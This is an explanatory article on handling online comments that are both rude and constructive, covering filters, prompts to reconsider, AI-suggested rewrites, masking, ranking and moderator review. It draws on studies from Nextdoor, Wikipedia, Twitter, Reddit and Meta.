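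When a site removes a comment that makes a serious argument but includes an insult, the commenter has more reason than most to feel unfairly treated, especially if the site just calls the comment toxic. The commenter has probably also lost more work, since constructive comments tend to be longer.

Hiding a comment without notice avoids an angry reaction, but the author may wait for replies from people who can't see it. The Nextdoor paper says that hidden actions like this have led users to form theories about "shadowbanning", which platforms have often denied doing. It also notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell authors when their content is removed or demoted.

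Harsher measures can drive away people a site would like to keep. Reddit banned several toxic communities in 2020. According to studies that Bao and Liu summarise, some toxic users then became more active, but most users posted less or stopped, especially the less toxic ones. These users had lost the place where they usually posted, so the result may not apply to someone who loses a single comment.

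### Readers of a filtered page

Each of the two Nextdoor trials included 100,000 members, half of whom got the filter. In the first, in 2022, the filter hid a comment once a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. In the second, which began in November 2023, the filter used Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and hid those scoring 0.7 or more.

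The first filter was slow, and many people had already read a comment by the time somebody reported it. It cut views of offensive comments by 12%, while the second filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither had a significant effect on how often members visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. The only other significant change was in the second trial, where the average toxicity of the comments members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it.

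The researchers argue that the first trial's filter might have been too weak to change behaviour, but that this can't explain the second result. The absolute numbers make that argument less convincing:

| Average per member during the trial | First trial, comments, 30 days | Second trial, posts, 60 days | Second trial, comments, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive views without the filter | 2.35 | 0.085 | 0.237 |
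| Offensive views with the filter | 2.07 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| Reduction | 12% | 95% | 70% |
| Views avoided | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The second filter prevented about one view of an offensive post for every four members over two months, slightly fewer than the first filter prevented in one month. This comparison is rough because the trials defined "offensive" differently. Without the filter, at most about one member in twelve saw any offensive posts during the second trial. Removing so little is unlikely to have changed how people used the site.

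The trials were also better at detecting some changes than others. According to the paper, each trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. In the second trial, that is about 7% of the average number of visits but more than a third of the average number of comments written, because most members wrote none and a few wrote many. A moderate change in how much people wrote could have gone unnoticed.

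The results provide almost no evidence about whether the filters hid useful content, because nobody labelled the hidden posts for usefulness. A furious post about a dangerous crossing would look the same in the data as an insult. The trials also can't show how authors react to losing their audience, because the filter was assigned to readers. Members without the filter could still see a hidden post, and its author received no notice.

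Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested a much stronger filter. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid from a randomly chosen group all text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that Detoxify scored above 0.3. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies, whereas the second Nextdoor filter removed about 0.1% of what members would have viewed.

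This time, people's behaviour changed. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which suggests that toxicity spreads between people.

A platform that sells advertising loses revenue when people spend less time on it, but they may be no worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 participants, seeing more toxic posts made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read more posts like a hateful one than to read more posts like a neutral one. There was no such difference between a post with swear words and a neutral one. People may click on hateful posts out of curiosity and still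 wish they hadn't seen them.

Kalra (2025) reports a far larger drop in use, in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Replacing the recommendation algorithm with random posts cut exposure to toxic content by 27% and use of the platform by 35%. Most of that drop probably happened because the random posts didn't interest people, so the experiment is poor evidence of how removing toxic content affects use.

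Hiding toxic content can harm readers in ways that don't show up in how much they use a site. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, hiding posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with users who still saw toxic content. On standard questionnaires, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of content at random had no such effect.

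The researchers think people lost some social connection. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities or organisations. An angry post from a friend still tells people what the friend is angry about. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable party leaning also came from the user's own side.

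If this is right, readers can feel the loss of a comment that offers no reason, evidence or proposal, and a constructiveness label wouldn't measure that loss. But a site has little reason to preserve everything that readers miss. Participants also came to view their own morality less favorably compared with other people's, possibly because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

This is one fairly small experiment with a low threshold, and its result is surprising enough that somebody should repeat it before sites act on it. The harm to users may also be smaller on a news site, where most commenters are strangers. Symptoms rose by only 0.01 standard deviations among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics instead of friends.

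### People who fall silent

These experiments measured effects on readers in general, not on the people whom toxic comments target. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages. For each editor who received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before and after it. They then made the same comparison for similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment:

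lost active days = fall after a toxic comment − fall after a non-toxic comment

Editors on English Wikipedia lost 1.2 days of activity after a toxic comment, and the loss ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French. It was larger for more toxic comments. Smirnov and colleagues estimate the total loss for the English edition at 265 years of one person's activity. Newcomers were especially vulnerable, and their chances of continuing were 1.8 times lower after a toxic comment on one of their first two contributions.

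The comments may not cause all of this. A dispute over an article can lead to an insult on an editor's talk page and also make that editor want to leave. But in a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors that the paper cites, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they stopped altogether. People chose whether to take the survey, so those with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

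The Wikipedia results concern comments on talk pages, which address the page's owner. They are therefore a reason to set the harm *H* in the decision rule higher for insults aimed at other participants than for insults aimed at politicians, and highest for insults aimed at newcomers.

Removing a comment protects its target only if the target hasn't read it yet. An automatic filter can act that quickly, but a moderator who deletes the comment the next morning mostly protects other readers.

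People who attract a lot of abuse often see deletion as the safest response. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 online content creators how they would deal with a hateful comment. The creators rated deleting it as best for their emotional safety, followed by ignoring it and then replying. They thought deleting and replying would make about equally good impressions on their audience, although deletion can bring accusations of censorship. The study recorded what creators expected and did not measure the effects of each response. It asked about hate speech, and creators might have answered differently about rude but useful criticism.

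Removal can itself silence people who have broken no rule, according to Bao and Liu's mathematical model. It describes a site with a majority and a minority political camp. A reader's enjoyment of a post is:

*U* = −*αH* − (1 − *α*)*V* + *ε*

*H* is 1 if the author belongs to the other camp, *V* is 1 if the post is toxic, and each is 0 otherwise. These variables are unrelated to the harm and value in the decision rule. The weight *α* is how much readers care about the author's camp compared with toxicity, and *ε* is a random difference in taste, between −1 and 1. A reader likes the post if *U* is at least 0 and dislikes it if *U* is at or below a negative cut-off.

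Suppose 70% of readers belong to the majority, *α* is 0.6 and the cut-off is −0.5. Among 100 readers, a polite post from the majority gets 41 likes and 34 dislikes on average, while an equally polite post from the minority gets 29 likes and 46 dislikes. Removing toxic posts gives the polite ones more attention. If their readership doubles, the majority author's surplus of likes grows from 7 to 14, but the minority author's surplus of dislikes grows from 17 to 34. Authors who care about these reactions will write more if they are in the majority and less if they are in the minority, even though the filter treats both groups alike.

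No one has tested the model on a real site, and it assumes that toxic users can't learn to be polite. The Nextdoor trials found no significant change in how much people wrote, but their filters removed too little to test the idea. A site with a clear political majority could test it by comparing how many polite comments each side posts before and after the site introduces a filter.

### What users say they want

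Most Americans don't want platforms to remove posts that are merely rude, according to Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*. They showed 5,130 people a social media post and asked whether the platform should do nothing, add a warning label, reduce the post's audience, remove it or suspend the author. Most of the posts targeted LGBTQ people, billionaires or the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers. Some of these contained no toxic language, and the others were rude, intolerant or threatening.

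Compared with criticism free of toxic language, rudeness and intolerance each raised support for taking any action by 19 percentage points, and a threat of violence raised it by 42. When the target was LGBTQ people, about 11% of participants wanted the platform to remove the rude post, and about 11% wanted it to remove the intolerant one. For the threat, 25% chose removal and 27% chose suspension. When the threat was against a truck driver, only 8% chose removal and 6% chose suspension.

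Support for moderation depended heavily on the target. Averaged across the kinds of toxic post, 58% of participants wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ people, 36% when it was the Christian driver and 21% when it was billionaires. A second study of 3,734 people used attacks on Democrats and Republicans. Participants were not much more protective of their own party, though Democrats wanted somewhat more moderation overall.

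Participants could tell rudeness from intolerance, but on average they wanted about the same response to both. This complicates the argument that sites should tolerate rudeness and remove intolerance, because many readers would apparently leave both up. Most participants were bystanders, though, and averaging readers' preferences gives little weight to a small group that receives much of the abuse.

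People can support stricter rules on toxic content and still want to leave up a particular rude post. Bao and Liu cite a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of Americans supported tighter platform rules on toxic content. Respondents may have been thinking of threats and harassment, which four in ten Americans in the same survey said they had experienced. Tighter rules also needn't mean removal. Pradel and colleagues found that many people who wanted action preferred something milder than removal.

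The experiments didn't vary whether the toxic posts made a useful point, so they don't show whether an argument makes people more willing to tolerate an insult. A site could test this by showing readers two versions of the same rude comment, one with an argument and one without.

### Official figures on mistaken removals

Meta's detailed figures on mistaken removals are easy to misread. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats this estimate, which excludes large spam attacks. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would search automatically for illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports,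 Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

A platform can reduce the number of wrongful removals by removing less. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Even if the same share of removals had been wrong in both years, the number of wrongful removals of content classed as hateful would have fallen by 54%. SMEX, a digital rights group, warns that figures from before and after January 2025 are hard to compare because Meta's policy changes also affect what it counts as a violation.

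The share of removals that are wrong is more informative. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. This error rate looks lower than the estimate for December 2024, if both figures cover the same kinds of action.

Wrongful removals can look rare when measured as a share of all content, even if there are many of them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted in the third quarter of 2025. For the same quarter, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* quotes Meta's figures of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which together come to over half a million a day. In the following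 quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Leaving more content up also had drawbacks for users. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent content and harassment grew on Facebook even as Meta made fewer mistakes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of abusive comments aimed at US politicians, in which hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after the change, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Political events may explain part of the increase, but weaker enforcement probably contributed.

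Meta's overall error figures cover all of its rules, including those on nudity, drugs and terrorism, so they are not error rates for toxic comments. They also leave out useful comments that did break a rule.

Appeals are another way to find mistakes. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. These figures cover all kinds of rules, not just those on toxicity. A reversal rate also isn't an error rate, because commenters choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 removals, of which 900 are wrong. If 400 commenters appeal and the platform restores 200 of their comments, it reverses 50% of the appealed decisions but only 2% of all removals, while the true error rate is 9%.

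People who put work into a comment have more reason to appeal its removal, so appeals are a good place to look for constructive comments that were removed. Reviewers could record separately whether an appealed comment is toxic and whether it is constructive. If it is both, the site's rules may still require rejecting the appeal, but the site would have a record that the comment was constructive.

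## Choosing an action other than deletion

A site has several options besides deleting a comment it considers both rude and useful. Some apply before anyone else has read the comment, while its author can still remove the insult. Others apply later and depend on the site's judgment of the comment's value.

### Asking the author to reconsider

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider offensive replies before posting them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 users over six weeks. When users in the treatment group tried to send a reply that Twitter's classifier rated offensive, the prompt showed them their text and let them send, edit or delete it. The control group posted as usual. In a check before the trial, most raters called 95% of such replies toxic, so the prompt rarely appeared by mistake. When it did,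 the user could still send the reply with one click, whereas a mistaken deletion removes the whole comment.

Users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the six weeks, the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and its total number of replies didn't fall.

Most of the revisions did not make the reply less offensive. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 23 cases the user had made no substantive change, and in 18 they had only disguised a swear word, usually with asterisks. Raters who saw a larger set of revised replies, without the originals, found 34% of them inoffensive. These inoffensive revisions made up about 7% of all the replies that triggered the message.

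A site that prompts people to revise toxic comments and deletes those that are still toxic would save few useful comments. Suppose it prompted people about 1,000 comments that were both toxic and constructive, and they responded as the Twitter users did. About 75 comments would be revised enough to no longer be toxic, and the site would lose the other 925. If it used the prompt alone, it would lose only the 90 that people cancelled, but most of the insults would appear. People might revise more carefully if they knew that the site would otherwise hold the comment, as the commenting software Talk does. The Twitter trial didn't test this, because everyone was free to post without revising.

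Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after that, so Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing its wording and design from time to time. They didn't measure whether the cancelled replies contained anything useful.

### Offering a civil version

A language model can suggest better wording to a comment's author. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had 1,574 people chat online in pairs, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. It offered three alternatives to that person's first message of more than four words, and again at every other turn. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged that people can reasonably disagree, or used politer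 wording. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original.

People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The benefit went mainly to their partners, who had a better opinion of the conversation and became more willing to respect opponents' views. The assistant had no measurable effect on people's positions on guns. However, it offered suggestions on ordinary messages, not toxic ones, and someone who has just typed an insult may be less willing to accept help.

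Argyle and colleagues also checked whether rewriting had changed the messages' content. They sorted the messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found almost the same mix before and after. Like the distortion test of rephrased tweets, this test can miss changes in meaning. For example, "Ban these rifles now" and "I understand that people disagree about these rifles" share a topic, but only the first calls for a ban.

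For *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), researchers told Qwen-Max, a Chinese language model, to replace only the toxic expressions and keep the emotion, so an angry sentence should stay angry. Annotators then checked each rewrite individually. Of 5,132 samples, they accepted 482 rewrites unchanged, corrected another 1,085, discarded 2,856 as too toxic and set aside 709 as not toxic. Newer models would probably need fewer corrections, but no model can usefully rewrite a sentence that contains only abuse.

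A rewrite also cannot supply an argument that the author never made. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on harsh sentences from reviews of scientific papers, such as "I find this assumption absurd." The researchers concluded that a model can hardly make an unhelpful criticism more constructive without reading the paper, so it should remind the reviewer to say more. Similarly, a polite version of the comment "Another load of tosh from a GTA Liberal" would still contain no argument, but a site could ask the author which claim is wrong.

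The machine learning conference ICLR gave its reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. In interviews for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), some reviewers said that the feedback had led them to make more specific suggestions or adopt a more considerate tone. Others said it had led them to write more, which doesn't necessarily add substance, and one described just adding two or three sentences based on the AI's comments.

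### Consent and authorship

A rewritten comment appears under its author's name, so the author should see and approve it first. If a site changed "Trump is a racist" to "I disagree with Trump about race" without asking, readers would think the author's opinion was milder than it is. The assistant in the gun debate avoided this by letting people edit or refuse every suggestion. Consent means less if the only alternative is deletion, so a fairer design would show the author both versions side by side, let them edit either, and offer to send the original to a moderator.

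It is less clear whether readers should see a label saying that a model helped. A label might make a sincere comment look insincere, and an author who has approved every word is responsible for the comment, much as someone who accepts a spelling correction is. But if a tool adds "I can see you care a lot about this issue", the reader may credit the author with sympathy that came from the software. A site could avoid most of this problem by limiting its tool to removing insults.

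Writing tools can also make people sound alike. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that an AI writing tool built into Change.org made petitions more similar without making them more successful. Replacing an insult should have a smaller effect than helping to write a whole petition. A site can check this by measuring how much accepted rewrites distort the content of comments.

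Rewriting suits incivility better than intolerance, since politer wording only makes an intolerant comment harder for filters and moderators to notice.

### Sending comments to a person

A moderator can weigh a submitted comment's rudeness against its argument. Moderators can't read everything, so the order in which they see comments matters. Sorting by highest toxicity score puts the clearest abuse first, where their judgment adds least. They are more useful on comments whose harm and value scores are nearly equal under the two-score rule, or when wrongly keeping the comment and wrongly removing it would both do serious harm.

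Suppose a filter flags 2,000 comments a day, a fifth of them constructive, and moderators have time to review 300. If they pick at random, they will find about 60 constructive comments. If a constructiveness classifier sorts the queue and 60% of its top 300 comments are constructive, they will find 180.

A site can also save moderators' time by acting automatically only when two signals agree. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) needed to find Reddit users who had definitely written something toxic. They counted a comment if a moderator had removed it and Perspective scored it at 0.7 or above, or if an automatic rule had removed it and the score was at least 0.85. A site could apply the same test before deleting anything and send the remaining cases to a person. The test fails when both signals share a bias. For example, users and moderation algorithms both tend to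 flag accounts of racism, so their agreement is weak evidence that such a comment is toxic.

For 1,238 of the 12,000 comments that Kolhatkar and colleagues collected, raters were split fairly evenly on whether the comment was constructive. The outcome for such comments could depend on which moderator is working. A second reader is worth the extra work when the first is unsure, and should decide without seeing the first one's answer or the toxicity score.

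### Masking the abusive words

Masking hides the abusive words and leaves the rest of the comment in place. In the comment on Trump and Clinton, readers might see Trump called "a [hidden]", followed by the full argument about who should run next. Readers can see where the site stepped in, and the author doesn't appear to have written anything they didn't write. The site can also let readers click to see the hidden words. Masking requires a system that identifies the abusive words, since a single score for the whole comment doesn't locate them.

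Asterisks alone probably achieve little, because readers can fill in the letters. Katsaros and colleagues counted a reply with a disguised swear word as just as offensive as one with the word spelled out, but this was a rule in their coding scheme, not a measurement of readers' reactions. A site should therefore compare asterisks with complete masking on its own readers.

Masking works badly when readers need the offensive word to understand the comment. "Racist", for example, is an insult but also an accusation that the author may be able to support. A person describing what a security guard called them may need readers to recognise the slur. Masking also doesn't help with the many intolerant comments that contain no offensive word. Hiding individual words in the tweet that proposed putting several minorities on an island would not remove the proposal.

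### How constructiveness classifiers work

A site needs a constructiveness score to rank comments by what they contribute. The models that Kolhatkar and colleagues trained on C3 can produce one, but the model that used only measures of length did as well as any other. A model that used signs of argument, such as "therefore", "may" and "should", reached an F1 of only 0.76.

Length predicts constructiveness well because reasons, evidence and stories take more words. The correlation between a comment's length in words and its constructiveness label was 0.65. Other measures, including the readability score the researchers used, also partly depend on length.

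Padding could therefore move an empty comment up the page, as well as protect an insult from removal. To find out which models relied most on length, Kolhatkar and colleagues examined their mistakes:

| Model | F1 | Correlation of score with length, among errors | Average length of constructive comments missed | Average length of others wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features | 0.91 | 0.75 | 42 | 63 |
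| biLSTM, which reads word by word in both directions | 0.93 | 0.76 | 45 | 69 |
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.56 | 37 | 49 |
| Convolutional neural network (CNN) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 49 | 59 |

All four models tended to miss short constructive comments and accept long empty ones as constructive, but the CNN was the least prone to this. It passes filters over the text, three to five words at a time, and keeps only each filter's strongest response, so repeating the same filler ten times adds almost nothing to the score. A longer comment still gives every filter more chances to find a phrase it responds to.

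The case for the CNN isn't conclusive. The gap between the last two columns is nearly the same for both models, at 10 for the CNN and 12 for BERT. When the researchers trained the models on comments from The New York Times and Yahoo and tested them on C3, the CNN's F1 fell to 0.72, below BERT's 0.78, although poor labels in that training data may partly explain this.

The researchers also didn't try padding any comments. A site can easily test the effect of length by adding irrelevant sentences to 200 unconstructive comments, cutting 200 constructive ones down to their main reason, and counting how many decisions change. The same test works for a current language model that follows a written definition of constructiveness. Such a model may not ignore length even when told to.

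### Ranking comments and feeds

Ranking keeps every comment on the site and changes which ones people see first. Saltz and colleagues tested it on 460 American news readers, who looked at ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a list of New York restaurants. One group saw comments in the order The New York Times had displayed them. The others saw the ten that Jigsaw's classifiers scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The average ratings for the political piece were:

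| Readers' judgment | Newspaper's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Interesting (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |
| A newcomer would get hostile replies (1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |

These differences are all statistically significant, but readers said they were no more likely to come back. For the restaurant list, ranking by constructiveness or personal stories made the comments more informative, but ranking by curiosity didn't. Readers of the list wanted recommendations, and the curious comments mostly asked questions.

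Many readers also disliked the length of the constructive comments, and one called them "a little exhausting". A classifier that favours length can therefore make a ranking worse for readers even if nobody tries to cheat it. A site could limit this problem by showing only the first few lines of each comment.

The experiment used one set of ten comments for each ranking and article, so a few unusually good comments could have influenced the results. It also doesn't show what happens to rude arguments, because the newspaper had already moderated the comments and Jigsaw's definition of constructiveness excludes disrespect.

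Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested ranking on people's own feeds. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of five new rankings or to the platforms' usual ones. One ranking promoted posts and comments with qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. Another also demoted those with insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage:

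score = average of the positive qualities − average of the negative qualities

This second ranking reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.042 standard deviations. Promotion alone had no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two rankings was not significant either, so these results don't show that a site has to demote toxic content as well. The effects are small. Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

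Together, the five rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes. They also made people's experience slightly worse, mainly because of two that added news or politically surprising posts. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the results, suggests that the team's lack of user testing may have contributed.

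The formula gives a rude argument a mediocre score. Suppose the comment on Trump and Clinton averages 0.6 on the positive qualities and 0.5 on the negative ones, while "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" averages 0.15 and 0.05. Both score 0.1, so they rank equally. If the site multiplies the positive average by 1.5, as it might under the two-score rule, the argument scores 0.4 and the compliment 0.175. Counting moral outrage as a negative quality also lowers the ranking of complaints about injustice, some of which deserve attention. Stray and colleagues measured the effect on readers' attitudes but didn't report how useful the demoted posts were.

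### When ranking amounts to removal

Moving a comment far down the page can have nearly the same effect as deleting it, because people may never scroll down to it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down people's feeds on X. The extension deleted nothing, but people saw 91% less of this content than the control group did.

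Few people seem to have noticed the changes to their feeds. The study also included a group that saw more hostile posts and two control groups, and 74% of all participants reported no effect on their experience. If the groups were similar in size, about half of the people whose feeds had changed must have reported no effect, even if everyone in the control groups did.

However, any order hides most comments on a busy page. The political article that Saltz and colleagues used had 1,317 comments, and their participants saw ten. Showing the newest comments first is no fairer to somebody who posted an argument at three in the morning. Secrecy makes ranking objectionable, because people can't challenge a demotion they don't know about. They also can't learn from it, as with the hidden comments on Facebook and Nextdoor.

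A site can answer much of this objection by explaining how it orders comments, offering a button that shows the newest first, and telling authors when their tone has made their comments less visible. It can also let readers choose the order. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by any of 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create their own feeds.

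Moving a comment down the page can take away most of its readers, even if people can still choose to read it. If 1,000 people would have read a comment in the old order and 50 read it in the new one, the comment has lost 95% of its readers. A site should count such losses alongside its deletions. Otherwise, it could report zero removals just by moving comments to the last page instead of deleting them.

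### Finding disagreements that stay civil

Ranking could also use the replies a post is likely to attract. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* offers a method for finding posts that people will disagree about without abusing one another. The method uses two small language models. One was trained on people's ratings of 3,556 Wikipedia topics to predict how likely a subject is to start an argument. The other was trained on 1.4 million Reddit posts to predict the average toxicity of the comments under a post.

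The researchers found that 8% of posts were toxic, but 53% had at least one toxic comment among the five to ten they examined. About three-quarters of the toxic posts had at least one, as did about half of the others. The correlation between a post's own toxicity and the toxicity of its comments was only 0.26, compared with 0.70 for the trained model's predictions. The original post's toxicity score is therefore of limited use to a site that wants to prevent fights.

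Posts about student loans, artificial intelligence and marijuana were often controversial without attracting much abuse, while posts about abortion, race and the January 6 riot attracted a lot. Controversial posts tended to get less toxic comments when they contained more questions, and more toxic comments when they named more people or places. The paper's "name-calling" measure counts proper nouns, so it includes neutral references to a politician. These are correlations, so rewriting an angry post as a question might not improve the replies.

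Using this method to rank posts could penalise people for other people's behaviour. A careful post about abortion might lose readers because the subject attracts abuse. A post can also attract little toxicity without being useful. One of the posts predicted to attract the least toxicity asked whether everyone could respond to global warming by moving somewhere cooler. The researchers haven't tested the method in a live feed. Until somebody does, it is safer to use it to show moderators which discussions to watch.

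### Talking with the author

After removing a comment, a site can still try to change how its author behaves. Foote and colleagues worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people whose toxic comments had been removed to talk to a chatbot. About 12% agreed, for a total of 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of these participants to a control group that did not talk to the chatbot.

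The study ran in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024, using GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. At first, the chatbots asked why the person had written the removed comment. Some told stories or cited the community's rules. Many people became defensive or found the chatbots condescending, so the researchers gave them a more casual tone and had them ask about online behaviour in general. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. But only 9% of people accepted the new invitation, which didn't mention the removed comment, compared with 20% before.

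Better conversations did not lead to better behaviour. Foote and colleagues found no significant difference from the control group, over the four weeks after the removal, in how toxic people's comments were, how much they wrote or whether moderators removed more of their comments. People who had been more toxic beforehand also had more hostile conversations, so the chatbot may have engaged mainly those who seldom caused trouble. The study could have missed a small improvement. A more capable model might do better, but many participants already knew that they had been rude, and a better explanation wouldn't necessarily help them stop.

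A conversation could save part of a removed comment by telling its author which words broke the rules and offering to publish the rest. This would be more modest than the chatbot conversations in this study, which were not meant to save comments. Foote and colleagues suggest letting people reverse a ban by engaging in good faith, which would give them an incentive to take part that nobody in this study had.

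### Five comments and what to do with them

Four of the comments below come from The Globe and Mail and cover every combination of toxic and constructive. The fifth is an invented threat: "Three accidents at that crossing since March, and the council does nothing. Councillor Reed leaves work at six. I'll be there with a bat."

| Comment | Before it appears | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Clinton: toxic and constructive | Ask the author to reconsider, and offer an edit that removes the insults | If unchanged, publish it and have a moderator check it |
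| "Another load of tosh": toxic only | Ask which claim is wrong | If unchanged, put it near the bottom |
| The strategist and daycare: constructive only | Do nothing | Put it near the top, and have a person check it if the filter flags it |
| "Another wonderful read!": neither | Do nothing | Leave it in the ordinary order |
| The threat: toxic and constructive | Hold it, and don't offer a rewrite | Keep it down, and have a person deal with it at once |

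For the comment on Trump and Clinton, the suggested edit should drop "Please stop whining" and "buffoon" but keep the accusations of racism and misogyny, which are part of the commenter's argument. If the commenter refuses the edit, the comment can stay up until a moderator reviews it, because its main targets are politicians who are unlikely to be reading. An equally rude comment about another reader should stay unpublished until a moderator reviews it.

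"Another load of tosh" fared worse under the two-score rule, which could only keep or remove a comment. Moving it to the bottom of the thread spares most readers a mild insult, and it does the site no harm if a few people still find it.

The threat contains a valid complaint about a dangerous crossing, so a constructiveness classifier might well give it a high score. If the comment has a 0.95 probability of being toxic and the site sets the harm of a credible threat at 20, the expected harm is 19. If it also has a 0.8 probability of being constructive and the site values a constructive comment at 1.5, its expected value is 1.2. That value would rise only to 1.5 if the comment were certain to be constructive.

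None of the milder actions would make the councillor safer. A threat moved to the bottom of the page could still reach the councillor or encourage somebody else, and a polite rewrite would hide the evidence of danger. The site should keep a copy of the original and, if a moderator finds the threat credible, contact the police. The newspaper can still send a reporter to look at the crossing.
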